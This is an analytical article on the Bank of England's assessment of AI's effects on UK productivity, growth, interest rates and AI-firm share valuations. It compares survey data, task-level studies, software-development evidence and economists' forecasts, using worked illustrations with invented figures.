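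Looking three years ahead, the firms in the panel think AI will lift their annual productivity growth by roughly 0.9 percentage points, around five times what they report so far. That would be slightly more than computing and telecoms added to growth in American output per hour in the early 1990s (0.87 points a year, on Crafts's figures). An expert interviewed in Moore's *Gains From AI Productivity Boost To Vary Widely* (June 2026) thought firms' expectations were realistic, but that gains could differ wildly across the economy, with output per hour falling in some areas over the next few years.

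The Bank describes the expected gain as "split roughly equally between faster output growth and slower employment growth", in a passage that Hermes quotes. On that split, a firm with 1,000 employees would after three years have about 1.35% more output and about 14 fewer staff than it would have had without AI. If every employer in Britain did the same, employment would be lower by roughly 460,000 out of 34 million. This could happen without anyone losing a job, since firms can leave vacancies unfilled.

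Only half of the expected productivity gain is extra output at the firms concerned. The other half comes from producing the same output with fewer people, which adds to national output only if those people find work elsewhere. If they do, national output gains the full 0.9 points a year. If they stay unemployed or stop looking for work, output per worker still rises by 0.9 points a year, but national output gains only about half as much. Bailey's "speed limit" for the economy therefore depends on what happens to the people these firms would otherwise have hired, which a survey of the firms cannot measure.

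### From faster tasks to a richer country

The difference between 0.1–0.2 points and 0.9 is close to what The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* calls the "AI ambition gap", the shortfall between a firm's actual results from AI and the technology's potential. The institute, a British research organisation, published its study, *The AI Ambition Gap*, at the end of October 2026 and estimates that closing the gap would add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth.

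The study combines a review of existing research from around the world with interviews with experts from business, academia and government, and includes no new measurements of British firms. It was commissioned by Bytes Technology Group, which sells software and IT services to businesses and so benefits if customers believe larger gains are achievable. The institute's summary does not explain where the 0.5 to 0.7 points come from, when firms might achieve them, or whether they refer to output per hour or per worker. The estimate is best treated as an informed guess about what good management could achieve.

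In its review, the institute found that the gains from AI shrink at each step up, from a task to a whole job, from a team to the organisation, and from the organisation to the economy. Almost nine in ten organisations use AI somewhere, but only 46% have got beyond pilot projects and only one in four has changed how people work to make the most of it. Just 6% of firms get 5% or more of their profits from AI. Software developers with AI tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it.

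The Bank's number is small largely because most workers use AI for no more than one to two hours a week. In the trials that the institute reviewed, AI let customer-support staff resolve 14% more queries an hour, and professionals finished writing and analysis 40% faster. Suppose someone with a 36-hour week uses AI for an hour and a half. At the customer-support rate, they do what used to take 1.71 hours, which saves about 0.2 hours, or 0.6% of the week. If they instead do writing tasks in 40% less time, they save an hour, or 2.8%. These gains are only for people who use AI. Including people who don't, and allowing for some of the saved time being lost, brings the average down towards the 0.5% that firms report. Large gains on single tasks are therefore consistent with a small gain for the economy.

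Even that calculation leaves out time spent on corrections. Heaton cites a finding that UK workers spend 6.4 hours a week fixing AI output. That is hard to reconcile with one or two hours of use, unless they are mostly fixing other people's work. At least one of the figures must be unrepresentative of the typical worker, and both rely on people's memory of how they spent their time.

The Productivity Institute is optimistic about Britain. Of the six countries it compared, the UK has the largest share of workers whose jobs AI is more likely to help with than to replace. It identifies the obstacles as management, skills and the redesign of whole workflows. Much the same obstacles held back factory owners when they first adopted electric motors, and Britain did not overcome them especially well then.

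### Growth from building AI

Despite the small productivity gain, Bailey credited AI investment with supporting the British economy, particularly business services, in his Zurich lecture of 9 November, "Central Bank independence in today's world". He had been moving towards this view for some weeks. On 16 October, nine days after the ServerNews headline about not expecting a quick benefit, Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026) reported him calling the economy more resilient than expected, amid signs of AI investment.

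Four days before the lecture, the Bank published an estimate that new AI-related activity had accounted for just under a fifth of UK GDP growth since the start of 2026, after allowing for the longer-run expansion of technology activity. For every 1% that GDP grew, this activity contributed a little under 0.2 percentage points.

The Bank said this growth seemed to come from the "upstream development and implementation of AI technologies", with little sign yet of broader gains from using them. An engineer who installs an AI system at an insurance company adds to GDP immediately, but it may take years to learn whether the insurer settles more claims per employee as a result. Bailey's remark in Zurich was about growth from developing and installing AI, whereas his October caution was about productivity gains from using it.

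This also explains why he picked out business services. Advice, software development and installation are mostly skilled labour, so when a British firm hires a British consultancy, most of the money stays in the country. Money spent on hardware mostly goes abroad, because Britain makes hardly any advanced chips or servers.

Building data centres has added little to US GDP so far because most of the money goes on imports. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated the gain at about 0.3%, even though the construction boom is set to be among the largest in the country's peacetime history. For example, if Americans spent an extra 1% of GDP on data centres and 70% of it went abroad, 0.3% would be left. Furman put the total effect at about 0.6% after including extra spending by shareholders who felt richer because of the accompanying stock market boom.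 He described the signs of productivity gains as "debatable and not large", which is close to the Bank's verdict on Britain.

Furman's 0.3% refers to the level of GDP, whereas the Bank's "just under a fifth" refers to its growth. Investment raises the *level* of GDP for as long as it continues, but it adds to *growth* only while it is increasing. If firms spend £10bn on domestic AI projects one year, £12bn the next and £12bn the year after, the contribution to growth is £2bn in the second year and nothing in the third. If spending then falls back to £10bn, it subtracts £2bn. Productivity gains, by contrast, last without spending having to rise each year. For example, an insurer that has learned to settle claims faster continues to do so.

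The fifth may also overstate the country's net gain, because GDP measures what each firm sells minus what it buys in from others. If a law firm pays a British software company £100,000 for an AI subscription, the software company's contribution to GDP rises by £100,000 and the law firm's falls by the same amount, unless the lawyers get more work done or charge more for it. If the law firm had instead bought a system to own and use for several years, statisticians would have recorded an investment and GDP would have risen straight away. Some AI spending also replaces other spending, such as on older software. Growth at the firms that sell AI is therefore easier to find in the figures than the benefit to everyone else.

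### What it means for interest rates

Bailey presented AI in Zurich as a favourable shift in supply that could raise sustainable growth, according to EconoTimes. He contrasted it with wars, which tend to push up prices while weakening activity. The contrast is fair over the long run, but in the short run AI investment uses labour and equipment before it helps anyone produce more. To a central bank, that looks like any other increase in demand.

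The table illustrates the sequence with invented figures. The economy's capacity starts at 100, AI projects add to demand from the first year, and most of the resulting productivity gains arrive in the fourth.

| Year | Other spending | Domestic AI investment | Total demand | Capacity | Demand minus capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.5 | 100.1 | +0.4 |
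| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 101.0 | 100.3 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.0 | 101.0 | 100.8 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.0 | 101.0 | 101.8 | −0.8 |

In years 1 to 3, demand exceeds capacity, which gives the MPC a reason to raise Bank Rate. In year 4, capacity exceeds demand, and the MPC could cut it. Only year 4 supports the argument, popular in the United States, that an AI boom justifies lower interest rates.

Jonathan Haskel, a professor at Imperial College and former MPC member, doubts that it works even there. Robinson reported his reasoning in *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates* in February 2026. In central banks' models, people who expect AI to make them richer start spending before the money arrives. If other spending in the table rises from 100 to 101 from year 2 onwards, excess demand in year 2 grows from 0.7 to 1.7, and the spare capacity of 0.8 in year 4 becomes a slight shortage. The productivity gain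 is as large as before but no longer creates room for a rate cut. *Productivity and inflation dynamics* (2026), a Bank working paper, similarly treats higher productivity as raising both supply and, through people's real incomes, demand, so the effect on inflation depends on the size and timing of each and on how the central bank responds.

Haskel's argument depends on how far ahead people look. A household with no shares and an uncertain job is unlikely to buy a new kitchen because of AI's effect on GDP in 2030, and it may well save more if it expects AI to make its work scarcer. But firms are already investing, and their investment doesn't depend on far-sighted consumers. If productivity gains come later than expected, as the Bank thinks they may, demand will run ahead of supply for longer.

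The MPC faced a version of this problem in November. It had voted 5–4 in February to hold Bank Rate at 3.75%, according to the earlier edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). At the meeting that ended on 4 November, it voted 8–1 to raise the rate to 4%, and the one dissenter wanted 4.25%. The main cause was energy. The conflict in the Middle East was in its ninth month, inflation had reached 3.5% in September, and the Bank expected it to rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027.

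AI was relevant to the committee's second argument. In July the MPC had judged that a weak economy would limit the damage from higher energy costs, because firms with few customers struggle to raise prices and workers with few alternatives struggle to win higher pay. By November activity had proved stronger than expected, partly because of AI-related activity, and the Bank of England considered that this had increased the risk of higher energy costs spreading into other prices and wages. Extra growth from higher productivity would have been much less worrying, because the economy's capacity would have grown along with its spending.

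AI also adds to British inflation through import prices. According to Hermes's account of the November analysis, worldwide demand for AI equipment, including memory chips, has raised the export prices of China and other Asian economies, and so the cost of British imports. A British shop that has never used AI therefore pays more when it replaces its laptops.

This does not make AI a major cause of the rate rise. If the economy is growing at 1.3% a year, which Bailey gave as its sustainable pace since the crisis, AI-related activity accounts for just under a fifth of that growth, or about a quarter of a percentage point. AI seems to be adding 0.1 to 0.2 points a year to output per worker. On those rough numbers, AI is pushing demand ahead of capacity by perhaps a tenth of a point a year, which is very small beside an energy shock expected to take inflation to 5%.

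## Could the gains arrive sooner than the Bank expects?

The 0.5% gain that British firms report covers three years, and for most of that time AI could do far less than it can now. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model that achieved it. The previous model in that line had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

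Fable 5.2 can work for days on loosely defined engineering problems while directing hundreds of other agents, and it costs a fifth less per unit of text than its predecessor. AI also does original research. In October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check.

An employer may gain nothing from such progress for a long time and then gain a lot at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a freelancer charges £100 for a project, an agent costs £2 to run, and checking the agent's work costs £10. A firm tries the agent first and pays the freelancer whenever it fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, the firm spends an average of £109.50 per project, which is more than the freelancer alone would cost. At 41.3%, it spends £70.70. The firm breaks even at 12%, a rate that no agent had reached on the index in October 2025. If many office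 tasks are like this, the Bank's survey mostly records what weak models did and is a poor guide to the next three years.

The example also shows what could go wrong. If checking costs £40 instead of £10, the firm saves nothing even at 41.3%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how agents perform on research tasks delegated by the company's staff. In October, agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Staff changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at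 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these figures undermine the fastest forecasts. Many of those forecasts extrapolate from a benchmark by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The benchmark measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared estimates based on the benchmark with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply that the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time would take a person about 12 minutes.

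The internal figures are a better guide to the economy than the benchmarks, because researchers' real requests are often vague, as is most office work, while benchmark tasks have clear right answers. The internal figures are still improving fast, though, and a doubling in seven months is far quicker than anything in the history of steam or electricity.

Cost is another obstacle for ordinary employers. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. An accounting firm would pay those prices, although OpenAI does not pay them for its own models.

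### If AI speeds up research

The wait for complementary inventions held back earlier technologies, but AI that can do research might shorten it. Some of those inventions would improve AI itself, so each model would help build a better one. Many AI researchers expect this loop to produce a sudden leap in what AI can do, but Naam disputes that prediction in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

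Some signs suggest the loop has started. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. METR examined Anthropic's progress in the autumn and found that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, it had no control group, and The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

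Even if the 1.9 is right, it shortens only part of the wait. The wait can be split roughly like this:

years until the main gain ≈ (years of research needed at the old pace ÷ speed-up) + years for firms to reorganise

Suppose the main gain would have taken ten years, four for further inventions and six for reorganisation. Speeding up research to 1.9 times the old pace would cut the total to 8.1 years, and ten times the old pace would cut it to 6.4. AI would have to speed up the reorganisation as well to bring the total much below that.

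Growth theorists have made a similar point. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews their work. Aghion and colleagues showed in 2017 that automating research could in principle make growth accelerate without limit, but that the sectors hardest to improve, which the economist Charles Jones calls "weak links", would hold it back. However, one 2026 model produces runaway growth despite these bottlenecks if task automation advances quickly enough.

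Faster research also creates more work for the people who check it. OpenAI withdrew three of its October mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others the same day. Mathematicians can often find a mistake by reading a proof or running it through a computer, but a hospital may have to try a new way of scheduling operations for a year to find out whether it is better.

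### From writing code to finished software

Software is the best place to look for an early payoff, because no other industry uses AI agents so heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits for approval. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

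The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave much smaller estimates.

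Ten months is encouraging for anyone who expects an early payoff. The gain was only about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew with practice, so there was a short learning period. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to please their managers. In April the company spent a modest $856 per developer on its main AI tool, a small fraction of what OpenAI's researchers used.

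But the company was unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on use and managers keen to experiment, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry. Even there, starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Banks, insurers and government departments run largely on old code, so, like the factory owners who already had a working steam engine, they may be slower to benefit.

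The extra code also had to be reviewed, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and more of those reviews were approvals without a comment. AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that automated review can relieve the bottleneck, although the reversal rate would not reveal code that works now but will be hard to maintain later.

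He and colleagues counted code only up to the point where it entered the product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

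| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Separate projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits are up by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next step, which measures how easily one can replace the other. This is low, since at zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other.

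A simplified version with one step and equal weights shows how much that matters. Set code and review both at 1 to begin with. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code and review capacity stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. But if review capacity doubles along with the code, output doubles. Limited review capacity therefore explains today's disappointing releases, and output could rise suddenly once AI can take over enough of the checking. The company in the other study had begun to let AI do this.

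The gain can also disappear after an app is released. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps since the middle of 2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need time to find the good ones.

National statistics are too coarse to settle the question. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That is close to the 2% average for 2017 to 2024 given in MS2Discovery's *AI as an innovation*, a lecture summary from a Canadian research institute. Suppose software development makes up 2% of national output. If AI raised the output of finished software by 30% over four years with the same staff, it would add 0.15 percentage points a year to national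 growth, too little to detect in a figure like 2.1%. If the full 180% had carried through to finished software, it would add 0.9 points a year, which would be much easier to detect.

The lecture itself argues that AI is already visible in American productivity. It credits software, and the research that goes into software, with half of the growth in output per hour between 2017 and 2024, and with half of the acceleration since 2012–17. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, however, and the calculation covers software of every kind. It is good evidence that investment in software pays, and weak evidence about the current models. OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* allows that recent figures may partly reflect AI but notes how hard it is to find clear signs in official statistics. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes economic research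 and forecasts.)

### Adding up the tasks

Most economists who forecast AI's total effect add up its effects on individual tasks. They rely on Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result which implies that a small improvement in one activity raises total factor productivity by the cost saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which became the standard low forecast.

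*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) sets out most of Acemoglu's inputs. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. Where firms used it, they would save 27% of labour costs on average, a figure from early studies of call-centre staff and people doing writing tasks. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the work. Acemoglu also estimated that firms would find 23% of the affected tasks worth automating within ten years, based on research on computer vision.

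gain in total factor productivity over ten years ≈ 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

That is 0.07% a year. Higher total factor productivity also makes it worthwhile for firms to buy more equipment, and if capital's share of income is one third, output per worker eventually rises about one and a half times as much as total factor productivity. The result is about 0.1 percentage points a year, the figure that *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a policy brief from the European research network SUERF, gives for Acemoglu.

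The weakness of this forecast is that every input except labour's share can change as AI improves. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reported experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, which suggested that better models would bring a productivity effect of 175.1%. Using that figure in place of the 27%, the paper estimated a gain of about 20% over ten years.

That calculation overstates the gain in two ways. It leaves out the share of tasks worth automating, which amounts to assuming that firms will use AI for every task it can affect. It also treats a rise in output per hour as a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175.1% more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, so the labour cost of each task falls by 64%. No saving can exceed 100%, so even if AI did all the affected work at no cost, total costs would fall by only 11.3% (19.9% × 57%). A gain of 20% would require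 AI to affect more tasks, or people to buy much more of whatever it made cheaper.

With the saving corrected, the formula gives these results. Labour's share stays at 57% throughout.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Share worth automating | Labour-cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Better models only | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 1.7% |
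| Full adoption only | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| Better models and full adoption | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 7.2% |
| The same, with twice as many tasks affected | 39.8% | 100% | 64% | 14.4% |

Full adoption matters more here than better models, although the two are connected because firms find more tasks worth automating when AI gets cheaper and more reliable. A gain of 7.2% over ten years works out at about one percentage point a year on output per worker. That is close to the higher mainstream forecasts, and it doesn't require AI that can do everything a person can.

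### The range of forecasts

The OECD has produced several forecasts of this type. *Miracle or Myth?*, its 2024 paper on the United States, estimated the gains in total factor productivity and labour productivity (output per hour or per worker). *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci and colleagues (2025), extended the method to the rest of the G7. *AI meets trade* (2026) forecast income per head and took international trade into account. Most recently, the OECD's December outlook, reported in Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), forecast that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 points a year if people use it more widely and intensively.

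| Forecast | What it measures | Horizon | AI's effect on annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Labour productivity | Ten years | 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, cited by SUERF | Labour productivity | Ten years | About 1 |
| *Miracle or Myth?*, 2024 | Total factor productivity, US | Ten years | 0.25–0.6 |
| The same | Labour productivity, US | Ten years | 0.4–0.9 |
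| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Labour productivity, G7 countries most exposed to AI | Ten years | 0.4–1.3 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2025 | Productivity | Ten years | About 1.8 (20% in total) |
| *AI meets trade*, 2026 | Real income per head, OECD and G20 countries | Ten years | 0.1–0.95 |
| OECD outlook, December 2026 | Productivity | None given | 0.2–0.6 |
| British firms in the Decision Maker Panel, 2026 | Productivity | Three years | 0.9 |

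The British firms expect growth within three years at a rate near the top of the economists' range, while most of the economists' forecasts are ten-year averages. If the firms are right, the Bank is too cautious about when the gains will come. But a ten-year average does not show when growth arrives. Most of these forecasts would look the same whether the gains were one percentage point a year from 2027, or almost nothing until 2032 and then two points a year.

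Other central banks have not offered a firmer date for these gains. The Bank of Canada's *The AI transformation* (September 2026) states that AI is reshaping the economy but that its effect on output and jobs is uncertain.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the whole range of published forecasts of AI's economic gains to disagreement about how capable AI will become. The highest forecasts assume artificial general intelligence that improves itself, while the lowest consider only recent models and ordinary obstacles to adoption. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which reviews many of the same estimates, finds most of them conservative because they rely on historical data and treat AI as one more kind of information technology.

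For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and members of the public. The median respondent in every group, including AI company staff, expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecast. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress.

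In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Asked to suppose this had happened, the economists still expected growth of just 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% by 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). They expected total factor productivity to grow 2% in 2030, up from 1% in 2025. The experts differed mainly over what very capable AI would do to an economy. Disagreement about what AI will be able to do explained only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

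The economists gave those answers before the sharpest rise in the Remote Labor Index, and they might now give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance. But if they kept their other views, raising that chance to 50% would add only about a third of a percentage point to expected growth in 2030. They may be wrong about the effect on growth, since nobody has seen an economy in which machines do most tasks better than people. Still, a person can believe nearly everything AI companies say about their models and share Bailey's doubts about the timing.

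Much of the variation in the OECD's own estimates comes from different assumptions about how fast AI is adopted. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) quotes the scenarios for the G7, where labour productivity has recently grown by 0.6% a year. With slow adoption, AI adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to that growth. If AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and can also do more, it adds up to 1.3 points. The December outlook suggests that use is still closer to the slow path. Fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their work around it. Workers can start using chatbots as quickly as they did mobile phones, but phones did not require firms to redesign whole departments, such as claims handling.

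Britain could gain something even if its own firms are slow to adopt AI. *AI meets trade* finds that countries that lag in adoption can benefit from cheaper imports made with AI. A British retailer that buys its accounting software from an American supplier might pay less for it without changing anything.

A larger gap in the task-based method is that it counts savings on existing work but leaves out new products. Bailey himself expects new products and activities to matter more than cheaper old ones. Applied to steam in 1800, the method would have counted cheaper pumping and milling but missed the railways, which later supplied most of steam's contribution. The omission could make today's long-run forecasts much too low. It is a weaker reason to expect the gains sooner, because railways came decades after the steam engine, and Demirer and colleagues found that the extra apps had not raised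 total use of new apps, as measured by ratings or downloads.

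## What do the market values of AI firms assume about timing?

A share entitles its owner to part of a firm's future profits, so its price depends on both how large investors expect those profits to be and when they expect them. If the profits arrive five years late, investors who bought at a price that assumed the original date will have overpaid, even if the profits are as large as they expected.

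### From future profits to today's price

Investors value a future profit at less than the same profit today, because they could use the money elsewhere in the meantime and because the profit might never come. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which they mark it down. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 expected in one year is worth $100 now, and so is $121 expected in two years. A firm's valuation is the sum of all its expected profits, each marked down in this way. If profits grow at the same rate for ever, and that rate is below the discount rate, the sum simplifies to:

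value today = next year's profit / (discount rate − growth rate)

Suppose an imaginary firm will make $40bn next year and its profit will grow by 6% a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth $40bn / 0.04, or $1tn, which is 25 times next year's profit. The first ten years of profit account for only 31% of that value, and it takes almost 19 years to reach half. Most of the value therefore comes from profits too far in the future to forecast dependably.

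Bailey told the Economic Affairs Committee in June 2026 that the job of share markets is to value "the future stream of earnings", and he named three ways they could get AI wrong. Investors could overvalue the technology as a whole, expect its gains too soon, or treat every firm as a winner. Three illustrations with invented figures show what each mistake would cost.

In the first illustration, investors lower their estimate of the firm's total profits. The imaginary firm still makes $40bn next year, but investors now expect its profits to grow by 5% a year instead of 6%. Its value falls by a fifth, to $40bn / 0.05, or $800bn. The firm is still a great success, which is why Bailey could say both that AI may bring a "very positive benefit" and that investors may have misjudged the degree.

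In the second illustration, growth stays at 6%, but every profit arrives three years late. Investors discount each profit for three more years, so the value falls to $1tn / 1.1³, or $751bn, a loss of about 25%. A five-year delay cuts it to $621bn, a loss of about 38%. Each year of delay lowers the value by roughly 9%.

In a third illustration, four rivals compete for a market whose future profits are worth $1tn, and one of them will take all of it. If each has an equal chance, each is worth $250bn. But if the investors in each firm give it a 50% chance, each is priced at $500bn and the four together at $2tn, twice what the market is worth. No single price looks absurd, because any one of the four might really have a 50% chance, so the mistake is visible only in the total. Buying all four doesn't protect an investor, who would pay $2tn and receive $1tn.

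The second illustration understates the effect of a delay on a firm that has to spend heavily before it earns anything. Suppose that the $1tn of future profits depends on $400bn of data centres that the firm must build now, so that it is worth $600bn after that cost. The same three-year delay in profits, with no delay in the spending, reduces the firm's value to $751bn minus $400bn, or $351bn, a fall of 41%.

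These bills are growing quickly. The hyperscalers are the few very large technology firms that build and run most of the data centres used for AI. The Bank counts five: Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In December 2025 analysts expected these five to invest a little under $600bn in 2028. By the time of the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the same estimate had passed $1tn. But the hyperscalers also have large businesses that don't depend on AI. If AI accounts for half of a firm's value, a delay that reduces that half by 25% reduces the firm's total value by 12.5%.

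### "Priced to be a winner"

Of his three points, Bailey has most often repeated that "everybody is currently priced to be a winner". He said this to the Lords and used almost the same words to the BBC on 1 October, when he added an example that Dina quotes: "Google was not the first market leader in internet search. It was Netscape."

Netscape made a web browser, not a search engine. Alencar (2026), in *Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations*, describes it as the dominant browser of the 1990s, which Microsoft and others overtook. The slip doesn't hurt the argument, because the internet became as important as its admirers had hoped, but an investor who backed the early leader in browsers still picked the wrong firm.

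The argument depends on how far AI firms are competing for the same profits. A chip designer and a model developer can both succeed, because one supplies the other. Several large firms can also share a market, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do in cloud computing. To show that investors have priced in too many winners, someone would have to estimate the size of each market and compare it with the combined value of the firms in it. Bailey gave no such comparison to the Lords or the BBC, so his remark is a reasonable judgement based on history, but it can't show how far prices are too high.

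He gave the warning most fully in Zurich on 9 November, saying that AI's returns might be as good as investors expect and still "take longer to be realised than predicted", as happened with Edison and electricity. He accepted that the world probably moves faster now, but thought the returns could still come later than expected. According to EconoTimes, he also mentioned a loss of public trust. In the formula, that would mean slower growth, or a higher discount rate if investors saw the profits as riskier.

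Bailey stopped short of declaring a bubble, because "bubble spotting is an imprecise science". According to Alencar, he added that markets overvalue "uncertain future returns" and that this is essential to risk-taking. On that view, some overpricing is normal when investors fund a new technology, and it may be useful, since few people would fund an untried invention if they estimated its chances soberly.

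### How the Bank's warnings changed

By October 2026, the Bank had been warning about these share prices for a year. On 8 October 2025, its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) judged that valuations "appear stretched", especially on some measures based on past earnings, as Fortune (2025) reported. On such measures, American shares were about as expensive as at the peak of the dotcom boom in 2000, when investors had bid up internet companies shortly before a crash. The committee thought markets were "particularly exposed" if people became less optimistic about AI. Bloomberg Government's *BOE Says Soaring AI Valuations Risk Sharp Market Correction* (2025) reported the committee's warning of a correction, which is a sharp, broad fall in prices after investors revise their expectations. The committee also worried that a few firms accounted for too much of the market. The five largest made up nearly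 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which was the highest share in half a century according to AGCC, a chamber of commerce.

The best-known backward-looking measure is the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE. It divides the price of shares by their average earnings over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. The long average smooths out booms and recessions, but it makes any fast-growing firm look expensive. If the imaginary $1tn firm earned an average of $10bn a year over the past decade, its price is 100 times past earnings but only 25 times next year's. An investor could therefore answer the October warning by saying that the measure should have used future earnings instead of past ones.

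The Bank used stronger wording in December 2025. Commons (2025), in *DM BRIEF*, quotes the FPC's judgement that many risky assets were still "materially stretched", particularly the shares of technology companies focused on AI. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that the Bank extended its warning to British shares, whose valuations were close to their most stretched since the 2008 financial crisis. The Bank again compared American valuations to those before the dotcom crash.

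In *The world today*, a February 2026 speech at a conference in AlUla, Saudi Arabia, the governor tried to explain why markets had stayed so calm amid tariffs and political conflict (Bailey, 2026). One reason he gave was "fear of missing out", which investors justified by arguing that this time is different because of AI's expected effect on productivity. He saw "a risk of some complacency" and passed on a caution from the International Monetary Fund that AI might disappoint those expectations. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* reports that his deputy, Breeden, told the BBC in April that she expected "an adjustment at some point". In June a member of the Lords committee asked Bailey whether her outspokenness had surprised him, and he said it had not surprised him at all.

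By July the FPC had changed its main measure as well as its language. It now used the excess CAPE yield, which is past earnings as a percentage of the share price (the inverse of the CAPE) minus the interest rate on government bonds after inflation. With a CAPE of 40, for example, shares yield 2.5%. If government bonds pay 2% after inflation, shareholders get an extra 0.5% for the risk of owning shares. The Bank of England found that this extra yield on the S&P 500 was drifting down towards levels last seen in the dotcom bubble.

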